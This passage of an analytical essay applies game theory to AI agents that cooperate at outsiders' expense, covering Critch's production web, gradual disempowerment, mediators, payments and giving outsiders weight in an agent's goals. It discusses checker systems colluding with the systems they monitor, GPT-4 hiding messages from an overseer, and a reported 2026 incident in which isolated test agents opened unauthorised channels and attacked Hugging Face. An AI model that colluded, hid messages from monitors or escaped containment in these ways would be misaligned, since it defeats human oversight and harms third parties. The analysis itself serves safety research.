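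The scores cannot show whether the models would spare an outsider, because the welfare measure adds up only the two players' payoffs. In the weapons scenario this may do no harm, since a limit on autonomous drones probably also helps civilians. In the pricing example, the same measure would give the top score to two sellers who keep the price high, and it would count undercutting as a failure. A model that nearly always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma might therefore be good at negotiating arms limits but also collude reliably in a cartel. Cobben and colleagues' results do not distinguish a model that cooperates for everyone's benefit from one that cooperates with the other player regardless of the effect on outsiders.

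None of these three AI studies includes a passive party harmed by the players' choices. The pricing agents in the last section come closer because their buyers are outsiders, but those buyers are only a demand formula. A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could have two AI agents play Bland and Nikiforakis's game, with and without a chat channel, and vary $z$ far beyond what they could impose on a human participant. Half the agents could read a plain statement that a third party will be hurt, while the other half see only the numbers. If the agents chose Low with the statement and High without it, their restraint would depend on the label, as it did for the two models that refused the secret tools.

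## How stable agreement among AI agents could be catastrophic for humans

An agent that cares nothing for outsiders can ruin them only if it has the means and something to gain. In the extraction example, the two agents have both, but only one village loses its water. Some researchers fear bargains of the same form over things that nobody can live without, made by AI agents that nobody can overrule. Four conditions would together make such a bargain stable:

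1. The agents hold the decisive actions. What they do together is enough to bring about the outcome, and nobody else can block or reverse it.
2. Human losses enter no agent's goals, either directly or through consequences such as lawsuits and lost customers.
3. The agents have a joint gain. Some harmful outcome gives every agent more than any harmless outcome would.
4. The agreement holds. The harmful outcome is self-enforcing, or the agents can bind themselves to it.

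Every agent gains if they all move together from any harmless outcome to the harmful outcome $b$, so no harmless outcome is a strong equilibrium. If $b$ is self-enforcing, no harmless outcome is coalition-proof either. If no agent randomises, there are also finitely many outcomes to compare, so at least one coalition-proof equilibrium exists, and it must be harmful.

As in the extraction example, these steps don't depend on the size of the human loss, so they hold even if the loss is human extinction. Listing humans as players with no moves would not help, for the same reason it did not help the village. The proof shows only that the four conditions would be enough. Judging whether they will ever all hold at once requires evidence and forecasting.

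### What fails when a condition is missing

Suppose the village employs an engineer who can cut the power to the pumps. Both agents would still gain from extraction, but they can't extract unless the engineer leaves the power on. The proof then fails at the step where the agents move to $b$ by themselves.

Suppose there is no engineer, but each agent counts a unit of the village's loss as $w$ units of its own. Joint extraction is then worth $3 - 100w$ to each agent. If $w$ is above 0.01, this is less than the 2 each gets from restraint, so the agents would leave Extract/Extract together. If the village stood to lose a million instead of 100, any weight above one in a million would be enough.

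The joint gain can also disappear because extraction is less profitable. If it brought each agent 1.9, Restrain/Restrain would be the only strong equilibrium. But Extract/Extract would still be a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone gets 0. Agents that started there and couldn't talk to each other might stay, and the village would lose its water because they failed to coordinate.

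Finally, suppose a regulator gives an agent a payoff of 4 if it restrains while the other extracts. Each agent then does better by restraining, whatever the other does, so each would break an agreement to extract as soon as it took effect. The village is safe in this case, but a failed agreement does not always help outsiders. Companies that race each other for the same water can drain an aquifer without any agreement.

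Removing either the joint gain or the agreement prevents catastrophe through stable bargains, but not through races or wars. Human control over the decisive actions would guard against those too.

### An economy that serves its own members

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. Technology companies sell software that automates management, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

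For a long time people benefit. Goods are very cheap, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Courts find no harm, because they judge competition cases mainly by the effect on consumers, who are doing well. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it quiet. By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the facilities are too well defended for anyone to shut down, and people depend on them too much for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

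Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. The result is the same if engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or if banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Competitive pressure keeps the process going, so fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it.

The slow versions of the story may not describe a coalition-stable outcome. In an online exchange about the story, Critch described boards that each wish the others would slow down but can't arrange it. If all the boards would gain by slowing down together, they are like the two sellers who undercut each other, and a binding agreement among them would end the process.

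A faster version fits the four conditions better. Three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid conflict. All three gain by not fighting, nobody else can stop them, and human survival is not among their goals. It is less clear whether the agreement would hold, since each organisation also fortifies its sector in case of a later war.

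Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI *alignment* (making AI systems do what their principals want), objected that the companies in the story fail their own shareholders. A company whose AI systems served its shareholders would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders want. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Its automated chief executive would warn the board about the likely outcome. On this view, aligned agents pursue their principals' interests in every bargain, and the catastrophe can happen only if alignment has already failed.

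Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its automated chief executive to check in less often, because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have dropped theirs. The chief executive obeys, and its decisions gradually drift further from what the board would have chosen. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its principal satisfied while drifting from what the principal wants is a standard example of misalignment.

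They also disagreed about whether automated companies would jointly gain from cooperating. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Christiano doubted that competition would favour such companies, because an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose ground to one that sold it, and its owners would also want it to sell. Critch did not explain in detail how the companies would come to favour one another over their owners, so this part of his account remains a conjecture.

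Christiano also argued that looking after humans costs too little to put a company out of business. Suppose one owner reinvests 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is even smaller, because the owner keeps

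$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

of its original share. It would be about 6,900 times richer than at the start. This calculation assumes that property rights hold throughout. Christiano himself named war and insecure property as the likelier ways for such competition to cause harm.

The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown, and would probably do so if honest AI advisers warned them that they would otherwise be destroyed. Critch was less confident, and in 2021 estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. That figure is a personal judgement, not the output of a model.

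### People who are nobody's principal

If Christiano is right and every agent serves its principal faithfully, the two water companies may be happy with their agents, but the village still loses its water because neither agent works for the village.

Faithful agents protect outsiders from harms that principals would share. If joint extraction also poisoned the air and reduced everyone's payoff by 5, including the company owners', each agent would expect $3 - 5 = -2$ for its principal and would prefer restraint. Outsiders lack this protection from harm to land, rivers or wells, because such harm can affect some people and not others. Rich owners can also escape some shared harms, for instance by moving away or buying bottled water.

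Christiano's reply therefore answers the fear that everybody dies better than the fear that some people are ruined. It is least reassuring for people who own no shares in the companies that use these agents, can't afford an agent of their own, and live under a government that doesn't represent them. Shulman's argument has the same limit, because leaders who would act to save their own lives might not act to save a distant region.

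An aligned agent doesn't help either if its principal knowingly accepts a bad bargain. Critch quotes an example in which a businessman called Bob uses an AI system with strange goals of its own. Bob gets a great business, the AI system gets the future, and the rest of the world is worse off. Bob and the system both gain, so neither has a reason to leave the arrangement.

### How people could stop being players

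Most people are not outsiders to the economy today, because other people need their work, money and votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need has kept economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests. They report that in the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national income and wages have been about 60 percent for over a century. If machines did the work, both wages and the spending they fund would shrink.

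Suppose we change the extraction example so that the pumps need workers who live in the village, and the workers leave if the wells run dry. Joint extraction then brings each agent only 1 instead of 3, and Restrain/Restrain is the only strong equilibrium. If the companies later replace the workers with machines, joint extraction is worth 3 again, and Extract/Extract becomes the only strong equilibrium. The equilibrium changes because the villagers no longer do anything that affects the companies' payoffs. The agents' goals are the same as before, and nobody automated the pumps in order to hurt the village.

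Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar across society. Strikes don't work if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and boycotts don't work if the boycotters have little to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that grow rich from automation can also use their money to influence governments and public opinion in its favour. Each firm, office or government that keeps people in charge risks losing out to one that doesn't, so the process doesn't require a coordinated grab for power by AI systems.

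In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. The paper treats it as plausible that this could end in human extinction.

Gradual disempowerment could meet two of the four conditions by giving the agents control of the decisive actions and ensuring that human losses no longer hurt them. It does not establish the other two, that the agents would gain from a harmful outcome and that they would agree on one. Kulveit and colleagues partly fill this gap by pointing out that markets and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.

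*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. People would lose their influence only if automation continued until hardly anyone needed them, and a war, a depression or a political revolt could stop it while people were still able to strike and vote. People could also keep some influence as owners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital, redistribution or a universal basic income might support people for a while, but those who live on state payments have less bargaining power than those whose work the state needs.

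The historical figures support the argument's premise that rich economies have depended on ordinary people. They also show that, until recently, automation had changed what people did without making the economy much less dependent on their work. The claim that AI will break this pattern is a forecast.

### Cooperation that nobody wanted

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to. The paper calls the third kind *collusion*. That word usually refers to cooperation between rivals who would otherwise compete, like the two sellers, but the paper also uses it for agents whose interests already coincide and whose cooperation harms people, like the two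 water agents.

Collusion is a particular concern for safety methods that use one AI system to check another. These methods work only if the checker doesn't side with the system it is checking. If both systems can gain by hiding a problem, they are the players in the game, and the humans who rely on the check are outside it. Collusion could then give the agents control that people believed they had kept.

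Similar agents might not need to communicate to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss reasoning that some decision theorists recommend for a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of oneself: the other player will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate, I can expect cooperation in return. AI systems are easy to copy, so such situations could be common. In the pricing example, two sellers who reasoned this way would hold the high price even if they met only once, and buyers would lose the protection they get from the sellers' temptation to undercut each other.

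Hammond and colleagues say that most work on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination. The newer experiments on pricing and secret alliances add evidence of inclination, but only in simulated markets and games.

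### Making collusion hard

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, even very capable systems that nobody trusts. Collusion is hardest when there are many different systems with conflicting goals, narrow channels of communication and one-off tasks, and when a single defector can ruin it. In Drexler's designs, some systems propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and humans choose among the plans.

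Suppose 20 reviewers examine a dishonest plan, and each has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, the plan gets past all of them with probability $0.7^{20}$, or less than one in a thousand. If the reviewers are identical copies that all notice the problem or all miss it, the plan has a 70 percent chance of getting past them, however many there are. Much of the protection therefore comes from the differences between the reviewers.

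Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that 20 systems much smarter than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain from it. Drexler answered that nobody had shown this to be true of every possible arrangement. He needs only one practical arrangement that reliably prevents collusion, so describing others that fail does not refute him. This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it leaves open whether companies will build the safe arrangement and maintain it.

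In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models used unauthorised channels and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

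The incident shows that AI agents outside a simulation can act together at an outsider's expense. It does not show that they had reached an equilibrium, because nobody has established what each agent stood to gain or whether some group of them could have done better by leaving. It also does not refute Drexler, because it took place under conditions that he associates with easy collusion. The agents had similar tasks, and the attack went ahead even though hundreds of the agents in contact did not join it. But his designs rely on limiting communication, and OpenAI had wrongly believed that its agents could not communicate.

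Drexler's method can also leave outsiders unprotected, because reviewers protect the people who set their tasks. The water companies might hire twenty AI critics to look for ways an agent could cheat its owner, and none of them would object to draining the aquifer. The critics would help the village only if someone told them to look for harm to it.

### Who controls the decisive actions in late 2026

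The agents' control of the decisive actions is the condition furthest from being met. AI agents run on electricity and computers that people own and can switch off. Critch's production web can mine, build and power everything it needs without human help, but no such economy existed in October 2026. People still write the laws and run the courts. Hammond and colleagues also mention American legislation to require human oversight of decisions about nuclear strategy.

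This control is weaker in practice than it looks. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that groups of AI agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders. A commander can overrule a recommendation but may not have time to check it. Hammond and colleagues also noted that the law on who is responsible for an agent's contracts and the damage it causes was underdeveloped.

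In July, OpenAI controlled the hardware and which models to run. Yet it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Control over public releases would not have prevented the attack either, because, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

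People may also find that using their control would do too much damage. In one version of Critch's story, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The story is fiction, but the difficulty is familiar on a smaller scale. A city whose hospitals and food deliveries run on one company's agents would hesitate to switch them off, even with good evidence that the agents were harming someone elsewhere.

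Finally, the humans who control the agents are usually not at risk themselves. The two water companies could switch off their agents at any moment, but they have no reason to while joint extraction earns them more than restraint would.

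## What payments would achieve, and what is left without them

The village could save its wells by compensating each water company for the 1 it would lose by giving up joint extraction. Suppose the village pays each company 1.1 whenever both agents restrain, and the agents value the money as their companies do. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.1 to each agent, while joint extraction is still worth 3. The agents would switch together from Extract/Extract to Restrain/Restrain, so Restrain/Restrain becomes the only strong equilibrium. The village would pay 2.2 in total and avoid a loss of 100.

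### Bargaining over the water

Ronald Coase made this kind of bargain famous in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if people can bargain at no cost, and know who has the right to do what, they will agree on whatever is worth most to them in total. Restraint is worth 98 more in total than extraction, so the village should keep the water, whoever owns it. If the village owns it, the companies would have to pay more than 100 for permission to extract, and extraction would gain them only 2. If the companies own it, the village has to pay them not to extract, so it keeps the water but has less money. Coase also stressed that real bargaining has costs, which are often high enough to prevent a deal.

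Three parties may fail to settle even if bargaining costs nothing. Aivazian and Callen showed this in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), with an example of two factories whose smoke harms a laundry. The extraction example has the same problem if the village and both agents can sign binding contracts and pay one another, because any two of them can make a deal without the third:

- The two agents can extract, which gives them 6 to share.
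- The village can pay one agent to commit to restraint. The other agent's best reply is to restrain too, so the village loses nothing, and it and its partner have 2 to share.

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $v$ be what the two agents and the village end up with. No pair can gain from a separate deal only if

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 6, \qquad x_1 + v \ge 2, \qquad x_2 + v \ge 2.$$

Adding the three conditions and halving gives $x_1 + x_2 + v \ge 5$. But this total can never exceed 4, so some pair always has a reason to leave.

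For example, the village could save money by raising agent 1's payment from 1.1 to 1.3 and paying agent 2 nothing. Agent 2 would then get 2, and could persuade agent 1 to extract with it by offering agent 1 3.5 of the 6 and keeping 2.5. The village, facing a loss of 100, would make both agents a better offer, and the bargaining would start again. The original payments are stable only if the village can't withdraw them, for instance because the money is in escrow.

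### A promise that costs nothing

The village may not have to spend anything if the agents can't make binding agreements with each other. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies this possibility for somebody who wants to influence a game but can't change its rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. This person can only promise to pay players in certain outcomes, and the players believe the promise.

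In one of their examples, two users each choose between a fast and a slow machine. A user alone on the fast machine gets 6, and one alone on the slow machine gets 4. If they share a machine, each gets half what a lone user would get there. An administrator who wants them to separate promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, user 1 now does better on the fast machine and user 2 does better on the slow one. They therefore separate, and the administrator pays nothing because both payments were promised only if they shared a machine.

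The village can do the same by promising 3.1 to an agent that restrains while the other extracts. Restraining then earns an agent 2 instead of 0 if the other restrains, and 3.1 instead of 3 if the other extracts. Restraint is better in both cases, so both agents restrain and the village never has to pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least anyone must pay to make an outcome $a$ the players' dominant choice is

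$$k(a) = \sum_i \max_{b_i} \big[\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) \,\big],$$

which adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone. This sum is zero exactly when $a$ is a Nash equilibrium, as mutual restraint is. In the pricing example, somebody who wanted both sellers to hold the high price would have to pay 5 to each, because each could earn 10 instead of 5 by undercutting.

The village's promise turns the extraction example into a prisoner's dilemma, with restraint in place of undercutting. Restrain/Restrain is now the only Nash equilibrium and is therefore coalition-proof. But it is not a strong equilibrium, because the agents would still get 3 each by extracting together, compared with 2 each by restraining. The promise therefore protects the village only as long as the agents can't make a binding agreement to extract.

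A promise that costs the village nothing can't do better. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz consider outcomes in which no group of players could all gain by acting differently, whatever the others did. They prove that promises can bring about such an outcome at no cost only if it is already a strong equilibrium. If the village pays nothing under mutual restraint, each agent gets 2 from restraint. Each gets 3 from joint extraction, and the village can't reduce that because it can't fine anyone.

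The same theorem helps anyone who wants the agents to extract. Suppose a bottling company wants to buy the extra water. It promises 2.1 to an agent that extracts while the other restrains, which makes extracting each agent's best choice whatever the other does. This promise also costs nothing, because both agents extract and the payment never comes due. Extract/Extract is a strong equilibrium, so the agents have no joint reason to leave it either. Free promises therefore give the company a more secure result than they can give the village.

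If the agents can bind themselves, the village has to spend money. The cheapest way is to pay only one of them, because a joint deviation fails if a single member doesn't gain. The village could promise agent 1 a payment of 1.1 if both restrain and 3.1 if agent 1 restrains alone. Agent 1 would then always restrain, agent 2 would do the same to avoid getting 0, and the village would pay 1.1. But agent 2 would gain 1 from joint extraction while agent 1 would lose only 0.1, so agent 2 could offer agent 1 half of that gain to join in. To rule out such side payments, the village has to spend more than 2, the agents' total gain from joint extraction.

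### Outsiders who cannot pay

All these schemes assume that the village can make an offer that the agents believe and value. Monderer and Tennenholtz require both that whoever makes the promise can observe what the players do and that the players trust the promise. The village may not be able to tell from a falling water table which company is pumping. Its promise is also hard to believe without escrow, because an agent that had already saved the village by restraining alone could not make it pay the 3.1.

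Many outsiders can't make an offer. If the aquifer takes decades to run dry, the people who lose most may be children now or not yet born. A government or charity could pay on their behalf, but only if it already cares what happens to them. Others won't know about the danger until the wells fail, or won't have the money. Even a village that could easily afford the payment may not be able to collect it. If a hundred households would each lose 1, a contribution of 0.022 from each would cover the 2.2, but every household would prefer to let the others contribute.

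The agents may not want what the village has. A company accepts money because it can spend it, but an agent that acts only to maximise litres sold gains nothing from a payment that doesn't help it sell more water. In the catastrophic cases, people might have nothing to trade that the agents couldn't produce for themselves or take by force.

The ability to pay can also endanger outsiders. Suppose joint extraction earned each agent only 1.9, so both prefer restraint and the village is safe. If the agents can commit to extracting unless the village pays, carrying out the threat would lose them 0.1 each and lose the village 100. The village would rather pay any amount below 100 than let that happen, although it would have kept its water for free if the agents had known it couldn't pay. If the village gives in, other companies may also drill wells just to be paid not to use them.

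Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, point to a further obstacle to payments between AI agents: open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could make or enforce them. By contrast, a platform that already charges for computing can reward its users with discounts.

### The limit on voluntary schemes

If nobody can pay the agents, the village could still ask them to sign a pledge, follow a recommendation or let a trusted third party act for them. Such schemes add options to the game, and they are voluntary if they take none away. Without payments, they don't change what any outcome is worth to the players.

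Voluntary schemes without payments have a limit that follows from the definition of strong equilibrium. Suppose every player strictly prefers a harmful outcome $b$ to all other outcomes, and the players can bring it about together. If they can still do so after such a scheme is added, no other outcome can be a strong equilibrium, because every player would gain from a joint switch to $b$.

1. Whatever the players choose, the result is still one of the original outcomes or a lottery over them. Player $i$ can therefore never get more than $u_i(b)$.
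2. If the players ignore the scheme and carry out $b$, each of them already has the highest payoff available. No coalition can gain by deviating, so $b$ is still a strong equilibrium.
3. If the players use the scheme in a way that might lead to anything else, each of them expects less than $u_i(b)$. They would all gain by dropping out and carrying out $b$, so this use of the scheme is not a strong equilibrium.

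The coalition-proof test gives the same result. Carrying out $b$ is self-enforcing and better for every player than any arrangement that might lead to a different outcome, so the last step of the definition rules out the alternatives.

A pledge of restraint would therefore be no safer than a published recommendation, which the agents have a reason to drop together once they can talk.

### Mediators

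Game theorists have studied a voluntary scheme that is much more powerful than a pledge. A *mediator* is a reliable party that offers to choose actions for any player who signs up. It announces in advance how its choices will depend on who signs and sometimes on what the others do. Players can refuse and act for themselves. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) examines which outcomes a mediator can make stable against coalitions.

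Suppose a mediator in the pricing example announces that it will hold the high price for both sellers if both sign, and will undercut on behalf of a seller who signs alone. If both sign, each earns 5. A seller who leaves can earn at most 2.45, because the mediator then undercuts for the other. The two can't both earn more than 5, because their combined takings never exceed 10. Both signing is therefore a strong equilibrium, although the example has none without a mediator. The sellers don't need to meet every week or punish each other, and the buyers lose $h$ the first time the sellers meet.

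Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz present the same kind of contract as a solution to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and for the players it is one. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives another case, in which several computing jobs share one machine and each has a delay of 1. Moving a single job to a slower machine would remove the delay for the rest, but no owner wants to move theirs. A mediator can pick the job at random, and threaten to send all the remaining jobs to the crowded machine if any owner refuses to sign. With ten jobs, the total delay falls from 10 to just over 1. Davis and colleagues report that in every symmetric game, meaning one in which all players are in the same position, a mediator can use this method to achieve the best total for the players without any coalition wanting to leave.

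The pricing and extraction examples are both symmetric, so the theorem applies to them. The sellers' best total is 10, and the water agents' best total is 6, from joint extraction.

A mediator that wanted to help the village could promise to restrain on behalf of every agent that signs. An agent that left by itself would not be a problem, because it would get 2 by restraining anyway and 0 by extracting. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) analyse this kind of individual exit in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*. If a mediator can use the remaining players to punish anyone who leaves, it can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. In the extraction example, an agent can guarantee itself 1.2 by restraining with probability 0.6, so a mediator could hold the agents to restraint even if restraint earned them only 1.3 each.

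But if both agents leave together, the mediator has nobody left to act for and cannot punish them. They extract and get 3 each.

Large coalitions cause the same difficulty in elections. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, describe five voters who choose among four options by simple plurality. Two of them vote for option $a$, which wins because the other three, who all like $a$ least, split their votes. If those three agree to vote for $b$ instead, a mediator acting for the remaining two can't change the result. They prove that a mediator can sustain a result exactly when no group of voters has both the power and the wish to replace it. All the voters together can bring about any result, so a mediator can't sustain one if they all prefer another. People who are affected by the vote but can't take part, such as children, have no influence on which results a mediator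 can sustain.

### What a mediator can do for outsiders

A mediator has some freedom when several outcomes are acceptable to the players. Suppose the companies could also pipe in water from a distant reservoir, which would earn agent 1 a payoff of 3.5 and agent 2 a payoff of 2.5 and leave the aquifer alone. If the agents' plans don't match, they get 0 as before. Agent 1 would lose 0.5 by moving from piping to joint extraction, so the pair wouldn't move. Agent 2 would gain only 0.5, so it couldn't compensate agent 1 and still come out ahead. Piping and joint extraction are then both strong equilibria, and a mediator that recommended piping could save the village. If piping earned each agent 2.9, both would prefer extraction and leave the mediator together.

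A mediator that knows more than the agents can sometimes achieve more by withholding information. Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss platforms that influence their users by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose the aquifer is equally likely to be full or low. Joint extraction earns each agent 3 if the aquifer is full and 0.5 if it is low, an average of 1.75. Agents that don't know the water level would choose restraint, which earns 2. If a mediator told them the level, they would extract whenever the aquifer was full, and the village would lose 100 half the time. The limit on voluntary schemes doesn't rule out withholding the level, because agents that don't know it don't prefer extraction. But this protects the village only until the agents learn the level, which they could do by drilling a test well.

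Proposals for mediating between AI systems mostly aim to help the parties who use them. Madmon and Tennenholtz look at an earlier stage than most, when companies choose which agents to deploy. In their main case, two parties each pick one of 13 language models to bargain for them. The payoffs come from recorded bargaining between such models. A mediator that recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers to parties who follow its advice raises the sum of the two parties' payoffs by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original sum. If the same mediator advised the two water companies, it would aim for the highest sum of their payoffs, so it would recommend agents that extract.

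Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can affect parties outside the model and suggest including them as players when the effects are significant. This would improve the mediator's aims, but adding the village as a player wouldn't change the agents' payoffs, so they would still leave the mediator together. Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider platforms that forbid certain tools or models. This could stop the agents, but a ban, unlike mediation, isn't voluntary.

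Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that an outcome must meet two conditions to be safe from any mediator, including one that serves a cartel. Each player must be able to secure its payoff at that outcome by doing its own part, whatever the others do. Every other outcome must also give the players a lower total when their payoffs are measured on suitable scales. Restraint fails both conditions, because an agent that restrains alone gets 0 and both agents prefer joint extraction. Promising 2 to an agent that restrains alone would meet the first condition, and nothing would be paid as long as both restrained. Meeting the second without paying for restraint would require fining at least one of the agents more than 1 whenever both extracted, and the village would need someone with the power to collect the fine.

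The limit on voluntary schemes holds only if the agents prefer extraction, can extract without anyone else's consent, and still have a joint plan they can keep to. An outsider who can't pay therefore needs a change in what the agents want, who can stop them, or which joint actions they can carry out and enforce.

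## Giving outsiders weight in the agents' own goals

A designer can give the water agents a reason to spare the village by including its losses in their goals. With the weight $w$ introduced earlier, joint extraction is worth $3-100w$ to an agent instead of 3. The village doesn't have to pay, bargain, or even know that the agents exist.

### How much weight is enough

An agent that gives outsiders a weight $w$ above 0.01 prefers joint restraint to joint extraction. If $w$ is above 0.03, joint extraction is worth less than 0 to the agent, so it would stop extracting even if the other agent continued. The table lists the strong equilibria.

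| | Weight below 0.01 | Weight from 0.01 to 0.03 | Weight above 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only one agent cares** | Extract/Extract | Both outcomes | Restrain/Restrain |
| **Both agents care equally** | Extract/Extract | Restrain/Restrain | Restrain/Restrain |

A single agent that gives outsiders a weight between 0.01 and 0.03 is in the same position as a single caring player in Bland and Nikiforakis's game. It can keep a harmless arrangement going but can't end a harmful one.

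Payments between the agents narrow this range. Suppose agent 1 gives outsiders a weight of 0.015 and agent 2 gives them none. Moving from restraint to extraction lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.5 and raises agent 2's by 1, so both gain if agent 2 pays 0.6 to agent 1. If agent 1's weight is 0.025, the same move lowers its payoff by 1.5, which is more than agent 2 can offer. Agent 1 could then pay agent 2 to restrain, so only restraint is stable.

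The same reasoning works for any coalition. Suppose a deviation costs the outsider $H$ and brings member $i$ a gain of $g_i$ before it counts the outsider's loss. A member with weight $w_i$ wants to join only if $g_i > w_iH$. The deviation therefore fails if any member has

$$w_i \ge \frac{g_i}{H}.$$

If the members can share their gains, it fails when $\sum_i g_i \le H\sum_i w_i$. The same comparison applies to the lobbying example, where the companies could afford the permit only if the official's weight on the village was below 0.02.

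A small weight on outsiders is enough when the harm to them is much larger than the agent's gain, so the method looks most promising against catastrophes. Price cartels are harder to prevent this way. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, collusion brought each seller about 0.095 and cost the buyers 0.26. A seller would refuse to collude only if its weight on buyers was at least 0.37, and few companies would choose a pricing agent that valued a customer's dollar at more than a third of the company's own.

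A rule against causing harm could replace the weight. *Considerate Equilibrium* (Hoefer, Penn and colleagues, 2010) studies coalitions that reject any deviation that might hurt their neighbours in a social network. The neighbours there are players, but we can treat the village as a neighbour with no moves. The agents would then never switch from restraint to extraction, however small the village's loss. But if they were already extracting, the rule would give them no reason to stop, because it forbids only new harm.

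### Agents the others can do without

One caring agent can block a plan only if the plan requires its participation. Suppose there are three water companies, and any two of them can drain the aquifer. A company that holds back always gets 2. A company that extracts gets 3 if at least one other company also extracts, and 0 if it extracts alone. Company 1 cares enormously about the village, and the other two don't care at all.

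Agents 2 and 3 can stop restraining themselves together, without agent 1's consent, and gain 1 each. Once they do, the village loses 100 whatever agent 1 chooses. The weight agent 1 gives the village then makes no difference to its decision, so it extracts too and gets 3 instead of 2. A rule against taking part in harm would keep agent 1's pump off, but the village would still lose its water.

If two of the three agents have weights above 0.01, every pair includes one that would refuse, so restraint is stable. In general, if any $k$ of $n$ agents can do the damage, at least $n-k+1$ of them have to care. If any two of ten companies can drain the aquifer, at least nine have to care.

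### Mistakes about the harm

An agent can act only on the harm it expects. If it estimates the village's loss at 10 instead of 100, the weight needed to stop it from extracting rises from 0.01 to 0.1. An agent with a weight of 0.05 would then wrongly extract, even though it had taken the village into account. The designer could allow for such errors by making the weight ten times larger, but the agent would then reject many worthwhile plans whose harm it had estimated correctly.

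An agent that counts every loss will judge the extraction the same way if it is split into many small deals. A hundred deals that each bring in 0.01 and harm the village by 1 have the same ratio of gain to harm as one large deal. But if the agent rounds each loss to the nearest whole unit, 250 deals that each harm the village by 0.4 will do 100 units of harm in total, and the agent will count none of it.

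Harm can also depend on the total across all deals. If the wells fail only when pumping passes some limit, deals made well before that point or after the wells have failed do no damage. Only the deal that crosses the limit looks harmful, and when many pairs of agents are pumping, nobody may know which deal that is.

Agents may also care about different people. Suppose the aquifer serves two villages, and the agents can drain either village's wells or take half the water from each. Either way, the villages lose 100 in total. Agent 1 cares only about the northern village and agent 2 only about the southern one, each with a weight of 0.015. If they drain one village's wells, the agent that cares about that village gains 1 but counts a loss of 1.5, so it refuses. If they take half from each, both agents gain 1 and count a loss of only 0.75, so both accept. Because each agent counts only half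 of the total loss, the weight it needs in order to refuse doubles to 0.02.

### When concern makes things worse

Caring more can lead to worse outcomes even if nobody misjudges the harm. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who care about one another. A player with altruism level $\alpha$ tries to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,C_i + \alpha\,C,$$

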